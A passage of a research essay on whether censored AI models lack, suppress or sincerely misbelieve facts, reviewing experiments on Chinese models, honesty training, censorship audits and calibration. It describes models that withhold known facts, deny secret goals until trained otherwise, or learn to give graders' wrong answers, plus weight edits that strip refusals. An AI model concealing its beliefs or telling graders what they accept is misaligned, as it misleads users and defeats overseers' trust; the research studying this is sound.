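Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave the first demonstration directed at this problem. They wanted to know whether a model could recover a fact after someone had removed every explicit statement of it from the training text. In one experiment, they did the following:

1. Choose five cities, including Paris, and replace their names with labels such as "City 50337".
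2. Write about 5,000 training examples for each, giving its approximate distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.
3. Fine-tune GPT-3.5 on these examples, none of which reveals what the city is.
4. Ask the model which country City 50337 is in, or what people commonly eat there, without showing it any of the distances or letting it reason in writing.

The model answered correctly much more often than the baseline, so it had combined the distances during training and linked the result to what it had learned about Paris. In other experiments, models learned how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or described a mathematical function after seeing only inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But the ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

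The Paris experiment was easier than recovering a censored event because the model had thousands of clues about one location and already had a lot of information about Paris. It only had to match a new label to a familiar city. If censors remove an event completely, the model has no existing account to match the clues to and has to construct one. The coin and function experiments are closer to this case, but their answers were much simpler than a historical event.

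Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of these two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

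These questions specify which facts to combine, but a model inferring a censored event would have to find the relevant facts itself. However, current models can usually reason in writing before they answer, which should help them notice that several facts need a common explanation. None of these experiments deleted a real event from the pretraining data and then checked whether the model could reconstruct it. They make it plausible that a capable model could do so when the clues are strong, but they don't measure how often it would.

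### Are connected facts harder to remove?

One optimistic argument is that a model can infer censored facts from related facts that remain in its training text. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from trained models, gives simple examples. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that had apparently lost the fact that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still had the facts that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, which together imply the missing one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same point with family relations, since you can often deduce who someone's child is from other relatives.

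Historical clues are rarely that conclusive, but several weak ones can add up. Suppose the model that put the odds of the event at 0.3 after allowing for censorship also learns that Western governments stopped selling arms to the country that month. It estimates that this was ten times as likely if soldiers killed protesters as it was if they didn't. The odds rise to 0.3 × 10 = 3, a probability of 75 per cent. A second, independent clue that is five times as likely if the event happened raises the odds to 15, a probability of about 94 per cent.

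For a model that takes the text as complete, the same clues raise the odds only from 0.001 to 0.05, a probability of about 5 per cent. A state that omits an event can also weaken the remaining clues by supplying another explanation for them. If official text persuades the model that Western governments were looking for an excuse to punish the country, the embargo might be only twice as likely if the killings happened as if they didn't. That clue alone would then raise the odds from 0.3 to 0.6, a probability of about 38 per cent.

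The argument is also much stronger for famous events than for obscure ones. The killings of June 1989 affected trade, diplomacy and many people's later lives, so a censor would have a lot to delete. If police killed five people in a remote village and no foreign government noticed, deleting a few pages might remove all the evidence. Even for 1989, the surviving clues might show that something violent happened in Beijing without showing who died or how many. I find the argument fairly convincing for the broad outline of major events, but not for their details or for isolated abuses.

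A fact's connections to other facts don't always protect it. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that models recalled well-connected facts more easily before unlearning, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method preserved a weaker version of this pattern. Another reversed it, so the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive, probably because damage to one fact spread to others that shared the same weights. These methods edit a finished model, but something similar could happen with training text if a filter removed a whole cluster of related pages at once.

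### What does thorough filtering cost?

Removing one event from the training data probably reduces a model's capabilities very little. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8 per cent of their documents without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content, they found a slight loss in biology, a closely related subject, but none in more distant subjects. An event in political history has even less to do with writing code or solving equations.

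Restricting the text much more heavily does seem to make a model less capable. Talkie scored 49.8 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, only one point above GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with about an eighth as many weights. Levine and colleagues also trained a version of Talkie on modern web text, using the same design and amount of computing power. The modern version did better on average, even after they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, though the two were similar on basic language and number tasks. Some of this gap comes from poor scans of old books, so it overstates the effect of missing content.

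If a state also deletes every document that contains a clue to what it has left out, it may lose diplomatic histories, memoirs and legal texts that are useful for other reasons. Removing only individual words and phrases, as Rathi and Radford did, would preserve most of each document, which makes their method attractive to censors as well as safety teams. Ball and Hackemann (2026) raise this concern about data filtering in general in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, and note that keyword filters remove specific historical events more easily than abstract viewpoints.

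Clues to a censored fact may be harder to find than to delete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists errors and the web's many languages among the reasons filtering is difficult, even when developers know what they are looking for. A page about arms sales might never mention Beijing's protests, so a filter for the protests would let it through. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in unlearning, where someone has to work backwards from a fact to find the other facts that would let a model reconstruct it. A censor would have to do this across a whole corpus, and a more capable model might make connections the censor missed.

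## What does honesty training recover from models that are censored today?

Honesty training can get a censored model to report most of the sensitive facts it was withholding. In the main experiment, it raised the share of facts that one small Qwen model reported from 26 to 73 per cent, though the training material had nothing to do with China. A larger Qwen model, which already gave most of the facts, improved much less. The results are good evidence that several current models suppress knowledge of famous events, but weaker evidence that the training made the models more honest, because training unrelated to honesty can also reduce censorship.

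### How the experiment worked

Researchers who study lying in AI usually have to train a model to lie first, and a lie created that way may be unusually easy to detect. Casademunt and colleagues used Chinese models with downloadable weights instead, because their developers had already trained them to censor. The procedure went as follows:

1. Have GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics: COVID, the Dalai Lama, Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward, Hong Kong, Liu Xiaobo, Taiwan, Tiananmen Square in 1989, Tibet, the Uyghurs, Xi Jinping and Xinjiang.
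2. Ask Qwen3-32B each question five times. Score a false answer 0, a refusal 50 and a correct answer 100.
3. Keep 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting the number from each topic. Use ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test.
4. Ask GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these topics freely, each question 20 times. Split its answers into single facts, keep those that appear at least three times, and have a Google model check them. This produced more than 1,500 facts.
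5. Ask the censored model each question ten times, and have the Google model judge whether each answer states, contradicts or omits each fact.

One question was about what led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in late 2008. The reference facts include that he helped draft Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

A fact counts as recovered if more of the ten answers state it than contradict it. One answer that states the fact is enough if the other nine omit it, so the score measures what a user could learn by asking repeatedly, not what they would typically see.

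### What the training recovered

The honesty training used conversations in which a model followed either harmless or deceptive instructions. A user then asked whether the model's answer had been fully honest and unbiased. The censored model trained only on the final reply, which answered truthfully. None of the conversations were about the censored topics.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B before | Qwen3-VL-8B after | Qwen3-32B before | Qwen3-32B after |
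|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered | 26.5% | 73.2% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Facts contradicted | 43.8% | 20.2% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| Facts never mentioned | 29.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% | 6.1% |

GPT-4.1 mini recovered 97.8 per cent of the facts on the same test. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has eight billion weights and also handles images, closed about two thirds of its gap to that score. Qwen3-32B closed less than a third of its gap.

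The smaller model also improved in single answers, which on average mentioned 14.1 per cent of the facts before training and 52.3 per cent afterwards. Longer answers could explain why it mentioned more facts, but not why it contradicted less than half as many as before. Simply instructing the same model to be complete, unbiased and accurate had almost no effect, with 26.9 per cent of the facts recovered.

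Three models were too large for the researchers to fine-tune, so they tried two prompting methods instead. Both put the model in a situation unlike the ordinary exchanges in which it seems to have learned to censor. DeepSeek-R1-0528 recovered 26.1 per cent of the facts without these methods, 86.7 per cent with one and 92 per cent with the other. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 41.3 per cent to about 90 per cent with either method, and Qwen3.5-397B from 39.5 per cent to between 67 and 81 per cent. These results show that large models also hold the information, but they do not show that honesty training would bring it out.

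### Why this points to suppressed knowledge

The honesty training contained none of the 1,500 facts, so the model must have guessed the ones it recovered or learned them in earlier training. Some would be easy to guess. For example, if a question mentions a protest in Tibet, a model could guess that police arrested people. Others, such as the link between Charter 08 and Charter 77, would be very hard to guess.

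The facts also didn't come from a Western model through the training data. Casademunt and colleagues tried conversations written by Claude and others written by Qwen models, and the Qwen versions generally worked better. For the final test, they used data written by Qwen3-32B.

In the biology experiments, unrelated training also restored suppressed knowledge, but not knowledge that had been kept out of pretraining. The Qwen models' knowledge of censored topics therefore seems to be suppressed rather than missing.

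Alternatively, the models may know what critics say about China without believing it. A loyal party official could recite a foreign newspaper's account of 1989 and think it slander. This objection applies especially to one of the prompting methods, which gets the model to write in the voice of an unbiased AI, because the model may be producing what it expects such an AI to say.

To test lie detection, Casademunt and colleagues took the censored models' own answers, removed the ambiguous ones, and asked the models to judge whether the rest were accurate. They either presented the answer as another model's work or asked the model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased.

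| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged, as another model's work | 80.9% | 95.5% |
| True answers wrongly flagged, as another model's work | 8.3% | 29.0% |
| False answers admitted, as its own | 77.6% | 20.5% |
| True answers wrongly disowned, as its own | 27.0% | 51.6% |

Averaged over true and false answers, the models were right 86 and 83 per cent of the time when the answers were attributed to another model. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92 and 96 per cent on the same answers. Qwen3-VL-8B marked false official answers as wrong almost every time when they were attributed to another model, but admitted only a fifth of the same falsehoods when they were attributed to itself. If it sincerely believed the official account, it should not have marked those answers as wrong, so its behaviour looks much more like suppression than sincere error.

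A model could still get a good score by flagging anything that sounds like a government statement. The researchers also trained truth probes, which classified the answers with 71 and 83 per cent accuracy, and took this as further evidence that the models represent their censored statements as false. That evidence seems weak because the same probes barely separated true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so they may have been detecting something other than truth.

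DeepSeek's models write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows another check for suppression. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the final answers and found the largest differences on politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that referred to the Chinese government or used mobilising language. When a model uses material in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, it clearly has the information.

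### Did the models learn to be honest?

Some of the improvement probably came from damage to the censorship. As a control, Casademunt and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat questions and answers not specifically about honesty. This also made their answers about China more truthful, though the honesty data worked better. The comparison is rough because it used only the ten tuning questions.

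When the researchers kept Alpaca's questions but had DeepSeek write new answers, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that not just any further training can undo the censorship. The original answers may have helped by moving the models towards the manner, or the values, of an uncensored assistant.

Other methods worked without encouraging honesty. Editing the weights to weaken the models' tendency to refuse raised recovery to 85.7 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with 77.3 per cent from honesty training. For Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty training did better, with 73.2 per cent compared with 42.5 per cent from editing the weights. One of the two successful prompting methods also got most of its benefit from material unrelated to truth.

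In July 2026, other researchers tested directly whether the truth of the training data matters. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 bloggers from their writing and give its reasons. It named the wrong gender 29 per cent of the time. They then trained one copy on its correct answers and another on its wrong ones. For a second pair, they trained one copy on correct answers and the other on the same answers with the final word reversed. They then asked all four copies the 90 questions about China.

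All four copies used the Communist Party's framing around 14 percentage points less often than the original model. The copies trained on false answers used that framing and avoided the question no more often than those trained on true ones. Qwen had written all the training text, so the improvement can't come from imitating a Western assistant. This suggests that further training by itself reduces the censorship, although the DeepSeek version of Alpaca shows that it doesn't always.

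This negative result has limits. A model trained on a wrong answer about a blogger may learn the mistake without learning anything about deception. The researchers tried to address this by selecting 34 persuasive but wrong answers. In 74 per cent of these cases, a probe could read the right gender from the model's activations. Training on these answers increased the Party's framing only slightly and had no effect on the MASK honesty test. The experiment also didn't include conversations about admitting a deception, which the honesty training used.

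None of this weakens the case that the models had the knowledge, because damaging a model's censorship can't supply missing facts about Charter 08. But it matters for using honesty training as a remedy. Teaching a model to report its beliefs should make it more honest on every subject, which may not happen if the training only removes some of its censorship.

### What the test might have missed

Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over questions the model always refused. Under their scoring, three false answers and two true ones average 40, while constant refusal scores 50. A model that sometimes gives the true answer usually knows it, so choosing these questions made the researchers more likely to find suppressed knowledge.

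However, the bias is smaller than it appears. Five false answers average to a score of 0, so questions on which Qwen3-32B might have been sincerely mistaken also qualified. The researchers also used only Qwen3-32B to choose the questions, so the bias affects the results for Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepSeek less directly.

The fame of the subjects is probably a bigger problem. GPT-5.2 was asked for the most iconic and widely recognised aspects of each topic, so the results provide little evidence about obscure events, which a filter can remove from the training text more easily.

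Western models also supplied and checked the reference facts, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4.1 mini. This hardly matters for dates, arrests and names, but it matters more for contested subjects such as the origins of COVID, where contradicting GPT-4.1 mini isn't necessarily an error. The test also can't detect anything outside GPT-4.1 mini's knowledge.

After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B still failed to give about 27 per cent of the facts. It never mentioned 6.6 per cent, which could be unknown to it, suppressed, or left out because it wrote about other things. It contradicted another 20.2 per cent, and may still be suppressing those facts, guessing, or believing the false version. One prompting method cut DeepSeek-R1's contradictions from 24.8 to 2 per cent, so few of its falsehoods look like firm beliefs.

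### Where does the censorship enter?

The evidence suggests that much of the censorship is added after pretraining, although no single study establishes this. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (Baichuan) of the time, while no American model refused more than 2.8 per cent.

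Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the censorship didn't come only from gaps in Chinese-language text, because it would then have shown up mainly in Chinese. The difference between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't just less capable or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

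Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The language comparison also can't separate the effects of the two stages of training. A developer that thoroughly filtered its pretraining text in every language, as Chinese rules require, would produce a model that was ignorant in both English and Chinese. But an ignorant model would probably give wrong answers or admit ignorance, and there is no obvious reason it would refuse.

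In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of refusals that missing knowledge can't easily explain. They gave ten models the same political requests, changing only whether the subject was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models refused much more often when the subject was China. They also refused more when a request would help people organise, even if the purpose was peaceful support for the government. The models could tell criticism from organising when asked to, but refused some requests of each kind.

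A more direct approach is to compare a model before and after post-training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai did this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They trained the base version, which had only been pretrained, to reproduce the released version's internal activations on ordinary prompts. This removes most of the general differences between the two. They then measured the remaining differences on 518 groups of prompts, and the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics had the largest.

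With the base and released versions of Llama 2, an American model, the same group fell below the average for ordinary prompts. Qwen's post-training therefore seems to have changed how the model handles these topics in particular. The signal was much weaker than for backdoors that researchers had planted, and weaker still for a DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't show intent. It also doesn't show what changed, since either a new tendency to refuse or a new belief could produce the difference.

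Some evidence from newer models suggests that the censorship is fairly easy to remove. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), the company Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B and then asked it Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Censored answers to the 113 sensitive questions fell from 98 to 4. If the new answers are accurate, the original model must have had the information, but Interpretic scored the answers only for censorship and warns that a substantive answer isn't always correct.

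Evidence from distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, is less useful than it looks. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps and a model distilled from it that acknowledged them. But the second model may have known about the camps from its own pretraining. Casademunt and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama told far fewer falsehoods than the original.

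Some censorship happens outside the model. On the websites of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and others, separate filters block questions, search results and answers. They sometimes block an answer after nearly all of it has reached the user's computer, so in those cases the model didn't lack the information. Honesty training would have no effect on these filters, and people who download the weights avoid them.

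### How much do developers differ?

Chinese models differ a great deal, so results for Qwen don't necessarily hold for the rest. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an audit by the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. It counted a response as leaning towards China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favourably or sided with its authority. DeepSeek R1 had the strongest lean, followed by Qwen3.8 Max. MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and France's Mistral Large 4. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main areas of abuse.

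The models also censor in different ways. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and more often endorsed the official position. A study that counts only refusals would miss most of the censored answers.

Another audit, by the German company Aleph Alpha, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the models gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Balance is an imperfect measure of truthfulness, since an accurate answer can be one-sided and giving a falsehood equal space can count as balanced.

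The ranking also depends on what a test measures. Models from the GLM, MiMo and Kimi families did well on the 90 factual questions without any special treatment. But in the Vals AI audit, newer versions of Kimi and GLM were among the six models with the strongest lean towards China. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but a model's answer can state the facts of an event correctly and still favour the government's position.

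### Which condition fits which models?

Suppression best explains how Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 answer questions on well-known subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong. The evidence is strongest for the two smaller Qwen models, because both revealed facts they had withheld and identified their own false answers. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from prompting, which shows that they have learned the true account but leaves more doubt about whether they believe it.

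Slant is also common. Ozerov found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese, as the state media studies would predict. Telling models that a company in the United States was using them generally reduced the slant. A claim that a model drops when told it is working for someone else isn't a belief in the sense used here, but the model may still keep some other claims whoever it is told it is working for.

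Questions about sovereignty are harder to classify. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored 0 out of 10 in both Chinese and English, while MiniMax M2 scored 5 and 6. In its private reasoning, DeepSeek R1 used the official claim that Taiwan has always belonged to China, as a sincere believer would. But it also reasoned that it had to convey the core position of the One China principle accurately, which sounds more like following instructions. As with other disputed territories, it also isn't clear that there is a true account to suppress.

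There is little direct evidence that any of these models is uninformed about a major event, though the tests mostly left out obscure events. Nobody has shown that any of them is sincerely mistaken about an event either. The best candidates for sincere mistakes involve the facts that Qwen3-VL-8B kept contradicting after honesty training. Researchers could test whether the model knows those facts by asking indirect questions, like the one about Western arms sales in 1989.

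## Can honesty training correct a belief that came from the training text?

Honesty training can make a model report its beliefs, but it generally leaves false beliefs in place. Casademunt and colleagues found that it got the Qwen models to give facts they had been withholding, but a sincerely mistaken model isn't withholding anything. To change the belief, someone has to give the model better evidence, in its prompt or through further training. Outsiders can often do this, though a state can obstruct some of the methods.

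### What honesty training teaches

One method teaches a model to admit earlier falsehoods. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used this procedure on OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

1. Write 385 school-level questions, each with a correct answer and a false one.
2. Turn each question into two short conversations, one for each answer. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.
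3. Train the model on both of its replies, so that it learns to make mistakes as well as to admit them.
4. Give the model a long task with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights although they cost far more, and tell it to keep the goal confidential.
5. Ask whether it has a secret goal.

Before the honesty training, GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed to one at most 1 per cent of the time. The training conversations didn't mention secret goals, so the model's honesty had extended well beyond the topics they covered.

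Li and colleagues then tested whether the admissions have to be true or only have to match what the model believes. They picked very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer, which suggests a sincere false belief. They trained one copy to call this answer false and the correct one true, and another copy to do the opposite. The first copy mostly failed to become honest about secret goals. The second copy had learned only false statements about these answers, but it did much better, though not as well as with the original training.

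That is fairly direct evidence that honesty training acts on the link between what a model believes and what it says. A developer therefore can't simply add corrections to honesty training. If a model sincerely believes that nobody died in June 1989, teaching it to confess that this was false teaches it to say something it doesn't believe, which could make it less honest about other things.

In a later paper, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it really makes, and found that the honesty transferred much less well. This could be partly because the model believes its own mistakes, but strength of belief can't fully explain it, because training on mistakes the model made 65 per cent of the time worked about as well as training on mistakes it made 13 per cent of the time.

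They also showed the trained models wrong answers to new questions and asked whether these were correct. The copy trained on invented errors rejected 89 per cent of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never give, but only 27 per cent of those GPT-4.1 tends to give. The copy trained on its own mistakes rejected 47 per cent of the wrong answers GPT-4.1 tends to give. So a model can learn some doubt about its own errors, but the researchers needed an answer key to identify those errors.

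*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures honesty as MASK does, by comparing what a model says under pressure with its earlier answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86 per cent for accuracy but only 69 per cent for honesty. Training a model to raise its honesty score would push its statements back towards its earlier answers, whether or not those were true.

Honesty training also seems to need some dishonesty to correct. When Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 only on the admissions, and not on the mistakes, most of the benefit disappeared. In a November 2025 study of deliberately dishonest models, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, training on self-reports raised average honesty from 27 to 52 per cent across five settings, three of which used models trained to lie. OpenAI's researchers tried rewarding GPT-5-Thinking for a separate confession after each answer.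 The model already confessed quite well, and they found no confessions that deliberately left out misbehaviour, before or after training. Its confessions still improved somewhat, perhaps because they became more thorough. A sincerely mistaken model is likewise already honest about its mistakes, so the training has little to change.

Training a model to admit uncertainty also aims to match its statements to its beliefs, since the confidence it states should reflect how sure it is. Trainers can't observe how sure a model is, so they score its stated confidence against an answer key, which also gives them some influence over its beliefs.

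### What perfect honesty training would achieve

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It has true beliefs about 70, but its developer has trained it to deny 10 of those beliefs. It has false beliefs about the other 30 and states them sincerely.

| | Before | After perfect honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| True beliefs it states | 60 | 70 |
| True beliefs it denies | 10 | 0 |
| False beliefs it states | 30 | 30 |
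| Honest answers | 90% | 100% |
| True answers | 60% | 70% |

In this example, honesty training corrects the ten answers in which the model denied a true belief but not the 30 in which it stated a false one, so the number of true answers rises from 60 to 70. The gain depends on how many of the false answers were dishonest. If the model had instead denied 30 true beliefs and held ten false ones, the number would have risen from 60 to 90. A user who knows only that 40 of the 100 answers are false can't tell which of the two models they are using.

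### When are honest answers true?

Friedl and colleagues study eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report honestly on facts that its developers can't observe. They define an honest answer as the model's best guess and a truthful answer as a correct one, which lets them prove when the two coincide.

They represent the world as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and the agent's picture of the world as a second network. The agent observes some variables, written o, and has to give the value of a hidden one, Y. They assume that it never misreads what it observes, and that both networks contain the same variables. An agent is well placed to answer if, for every o that can occur, some answer y satisfies

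Pr(Y = y | o) = 1.

The condition is strict because it uses the real probabilities, not the agent's. The trusting referee in their football example doesn't meet it, because his linesmen are right only 99 per cent of the time.

They prove that a well-placed agent above some threshold of capability is truthful whenever it is honest. The proof uses an earlier result that an agent's probabilities approach the real ones as the agent becomes more capable. For a well-placed agent, the real probability of the correct answer is 1, so a capable enough agent gives that answer a probability above one half, which makes it the agent's best guess.

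The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its own score. A chatbot doesn't quite meet this condition, since its answers can end up on web pages that later models learn from.

A curated corpus can leave a model without the information it needs to tell which official claims are false. Suppose official text reports that nobody died in any of 100 police operations, when people actually died in 30 of them. If the model has no other information that distinguishes those 30, its best guess for each operation is that nobody died. Even an ideal reasoner that knew exactly how often the censors lie would honestly give 30 false answers.

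More evidence would reduce the errors. If reliable foreign reports described 20 of the 30 deadly operations, a capable model could get those right and make only ten errors.

### What if officials grade the answers?

Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see a model's beliefs. They usually reward answers that a grader judges to be correct, and graders make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues distinguish random mistakes from learnable ones. When mistakes are random, such as a grader occasionally pressing the wrong button, a model can still do best by giving its best guess. Let E be the answer the grader will accept. A mistake is learnable if the model can predict it, meaning that the most likely value of E given o differs from the most likely value of Y given o.

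Researchers have proved that if a grader makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns as much reward as possible will give the grader's answer, even when it knows that answer is wrong. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. It agrees with the grader because that earns the reward. A capable agent also has an accurate picture of the world, so when the grader is mistaken, the agent doesn't believe the answer it gives.

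If an official always accepts "nobody died", that mistake is very easy for a model to learn. If the training text let the model learn about the killings, the official's grading would reward it for denying them and produce a suppressing model. If the text hid the killings completely, the model's best guess would already match the official's answer, so it would earn its reward honestly and the grading would only reinforce what it believed.

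A state that controls only the grading tends to get models that lie on its behalf. Honesty training by someone else might undo this. But if the state also controls the training text, the models can come to believe the false claims they repeat.

Accurate grading doesn't remove the danger. If officials grade only chemistry and geography, and grade them perfectly, a model can earn full marks either by giving true answers or by giving whatever an official would accept. The two policies produce the same answers throughout training but different ones when a user asks about June 1989. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may produce the second kind of agent if it has no way to select between agents that perform equally well. The problem isn't specific to governments. The paper's example is an engineer who labels code correctly until the bugs become too subtle to spot.

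This theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. After GPT-4.1 was trained to admit errors about school subjects, it also admitted secret goals, which is some evidence that training can favour honesty over pleasing the grader. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could use a model's internal workings as feedback. That would help if the model is suppressing what it knows, but not if it sincerely believes something false.

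### Could a model learn to doubt official text?

The best reply to the pessimistic argument is probably that a model can be less confident in a claim without identifying it as false. If training taught models to state how confident they are, and to be less confident when all their evidence comes from one side, users would at least get a warning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models in this way. After each answer, the model states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

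R = c − (q − c)².

A wrong answer costs the model 0.81 if it was 90 per cent confident, but only 0.04 if it was 20 per cent confident. If the answer has probability p of matching the key, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²,

which is highest when q = p and then equals p². The model therefore does best if it picks the answer most likely to match the key and states that probability accurately.

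Damani and colleagues used questions that draw on two paragraphs of text, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, which is a bit like censorship. After ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03 and accuracy was about the same. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward.

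So a model can learn to be less confident when evidence is missing from its prompt. A censored event is harder, because nothing in the question shows that anything is missing, and the training text may contain an official account instead. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, also doesn't always carry over to new subjects. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a similar reward reduced a Qwen model's calibration error from 42 to 16 per cent on trivia but left it at about 33 per cent on maths problems.

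The result also depends on who writes the reference answers used in training. Newer methods such as *RL-ARC* (2026) still compare each answer with a "ground truth". If those reference answers include the official account of 1989, the model learns to give that account with high confidence. Leaving out political questions might not help much, because a state's text on chemistry and geography is mostly accurate. The model could learn from those subjects that whatever it has read many times is usually right, and apply that to politics too.

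In the earlier example, the model has 70 true beliefs and 30 false ones. If it can't tell them apart, it is perfectly calibrated when it reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer, but this doesn't help the user much. If it learns that 50 of its answers rest only on official text and that 30 of those 50 are wrong, it can report 40 per cent confidence in those 50 and near certainty in the rest. It still gives 30 false answers, but the user knows which 50 to check.

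On yes-or-no questions, the model could do even better by changing its answers. If it is only 40 per cent confident in "no", it should say "yes", and switching all 50 answers would cut its errors from 30 to 20. Calibration training can therefore change what the model believes as well as how much doubt it expresses. But to learn that official text is so unreliable, the model would need an answer key that marks official falsehoods as false, and a state is unlikely to supply one.

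Without such training, models seem to trust governments more than most other sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth, and attributed each table to an invented source. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Most models rarely chose "Can't be answered", though they had no good way to decide which source was right.

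That default is sensible for birth dates but probably less so for a ministry's account of its own soldiers. The experiment used made-up facts, English text and models with at most 72 billion weights, which had to answer without reasoning first. A current model that can reason about why a government might lie may well do better.

Honest reporting of sources could help even if the model's confidence is wrong. A model might say, "Soldiers killed nobody, according to the official reports, which are the only accounts I have." A user who reads that can see that the model has only the official account and look for others. But the model has to know where it learned the claim, and scripted articles lose their source labels as other sites repost them. Reporting sources honestly is much easier when they are in the prompt.

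### Contrary documents and web search

The simplest way to correct a model is to show it a document. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with the planet Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope. A document can similarly give a model direct information about something it could previously only infer, but the correction depends on whether the model accepts the document as true.

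There is reasonable evidence that giving a model accurate text can correct what it learned in training. Models with implanted beliefs often gave them up when a search returned a detailed true account, even though they had defended those beliefs in debate. Models that had never learned a subject could use facts supplied in the prompt. A model that suppresses a subject may also still work with text about it. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, had DeepSeek-R1 summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship, though the same model refused direct questions or answered them with official slogans.

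Conflicting documents are more of a problem. If a user supplies a witness's account and the prompt also contains a ministry's denial, the preferences that Schuster and colleagues found would favour the ministry. But when the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, every model preferred it to the government's. Listing two users above a single table had much less effect, so the models were responding to the repeated text and not to the number of users.

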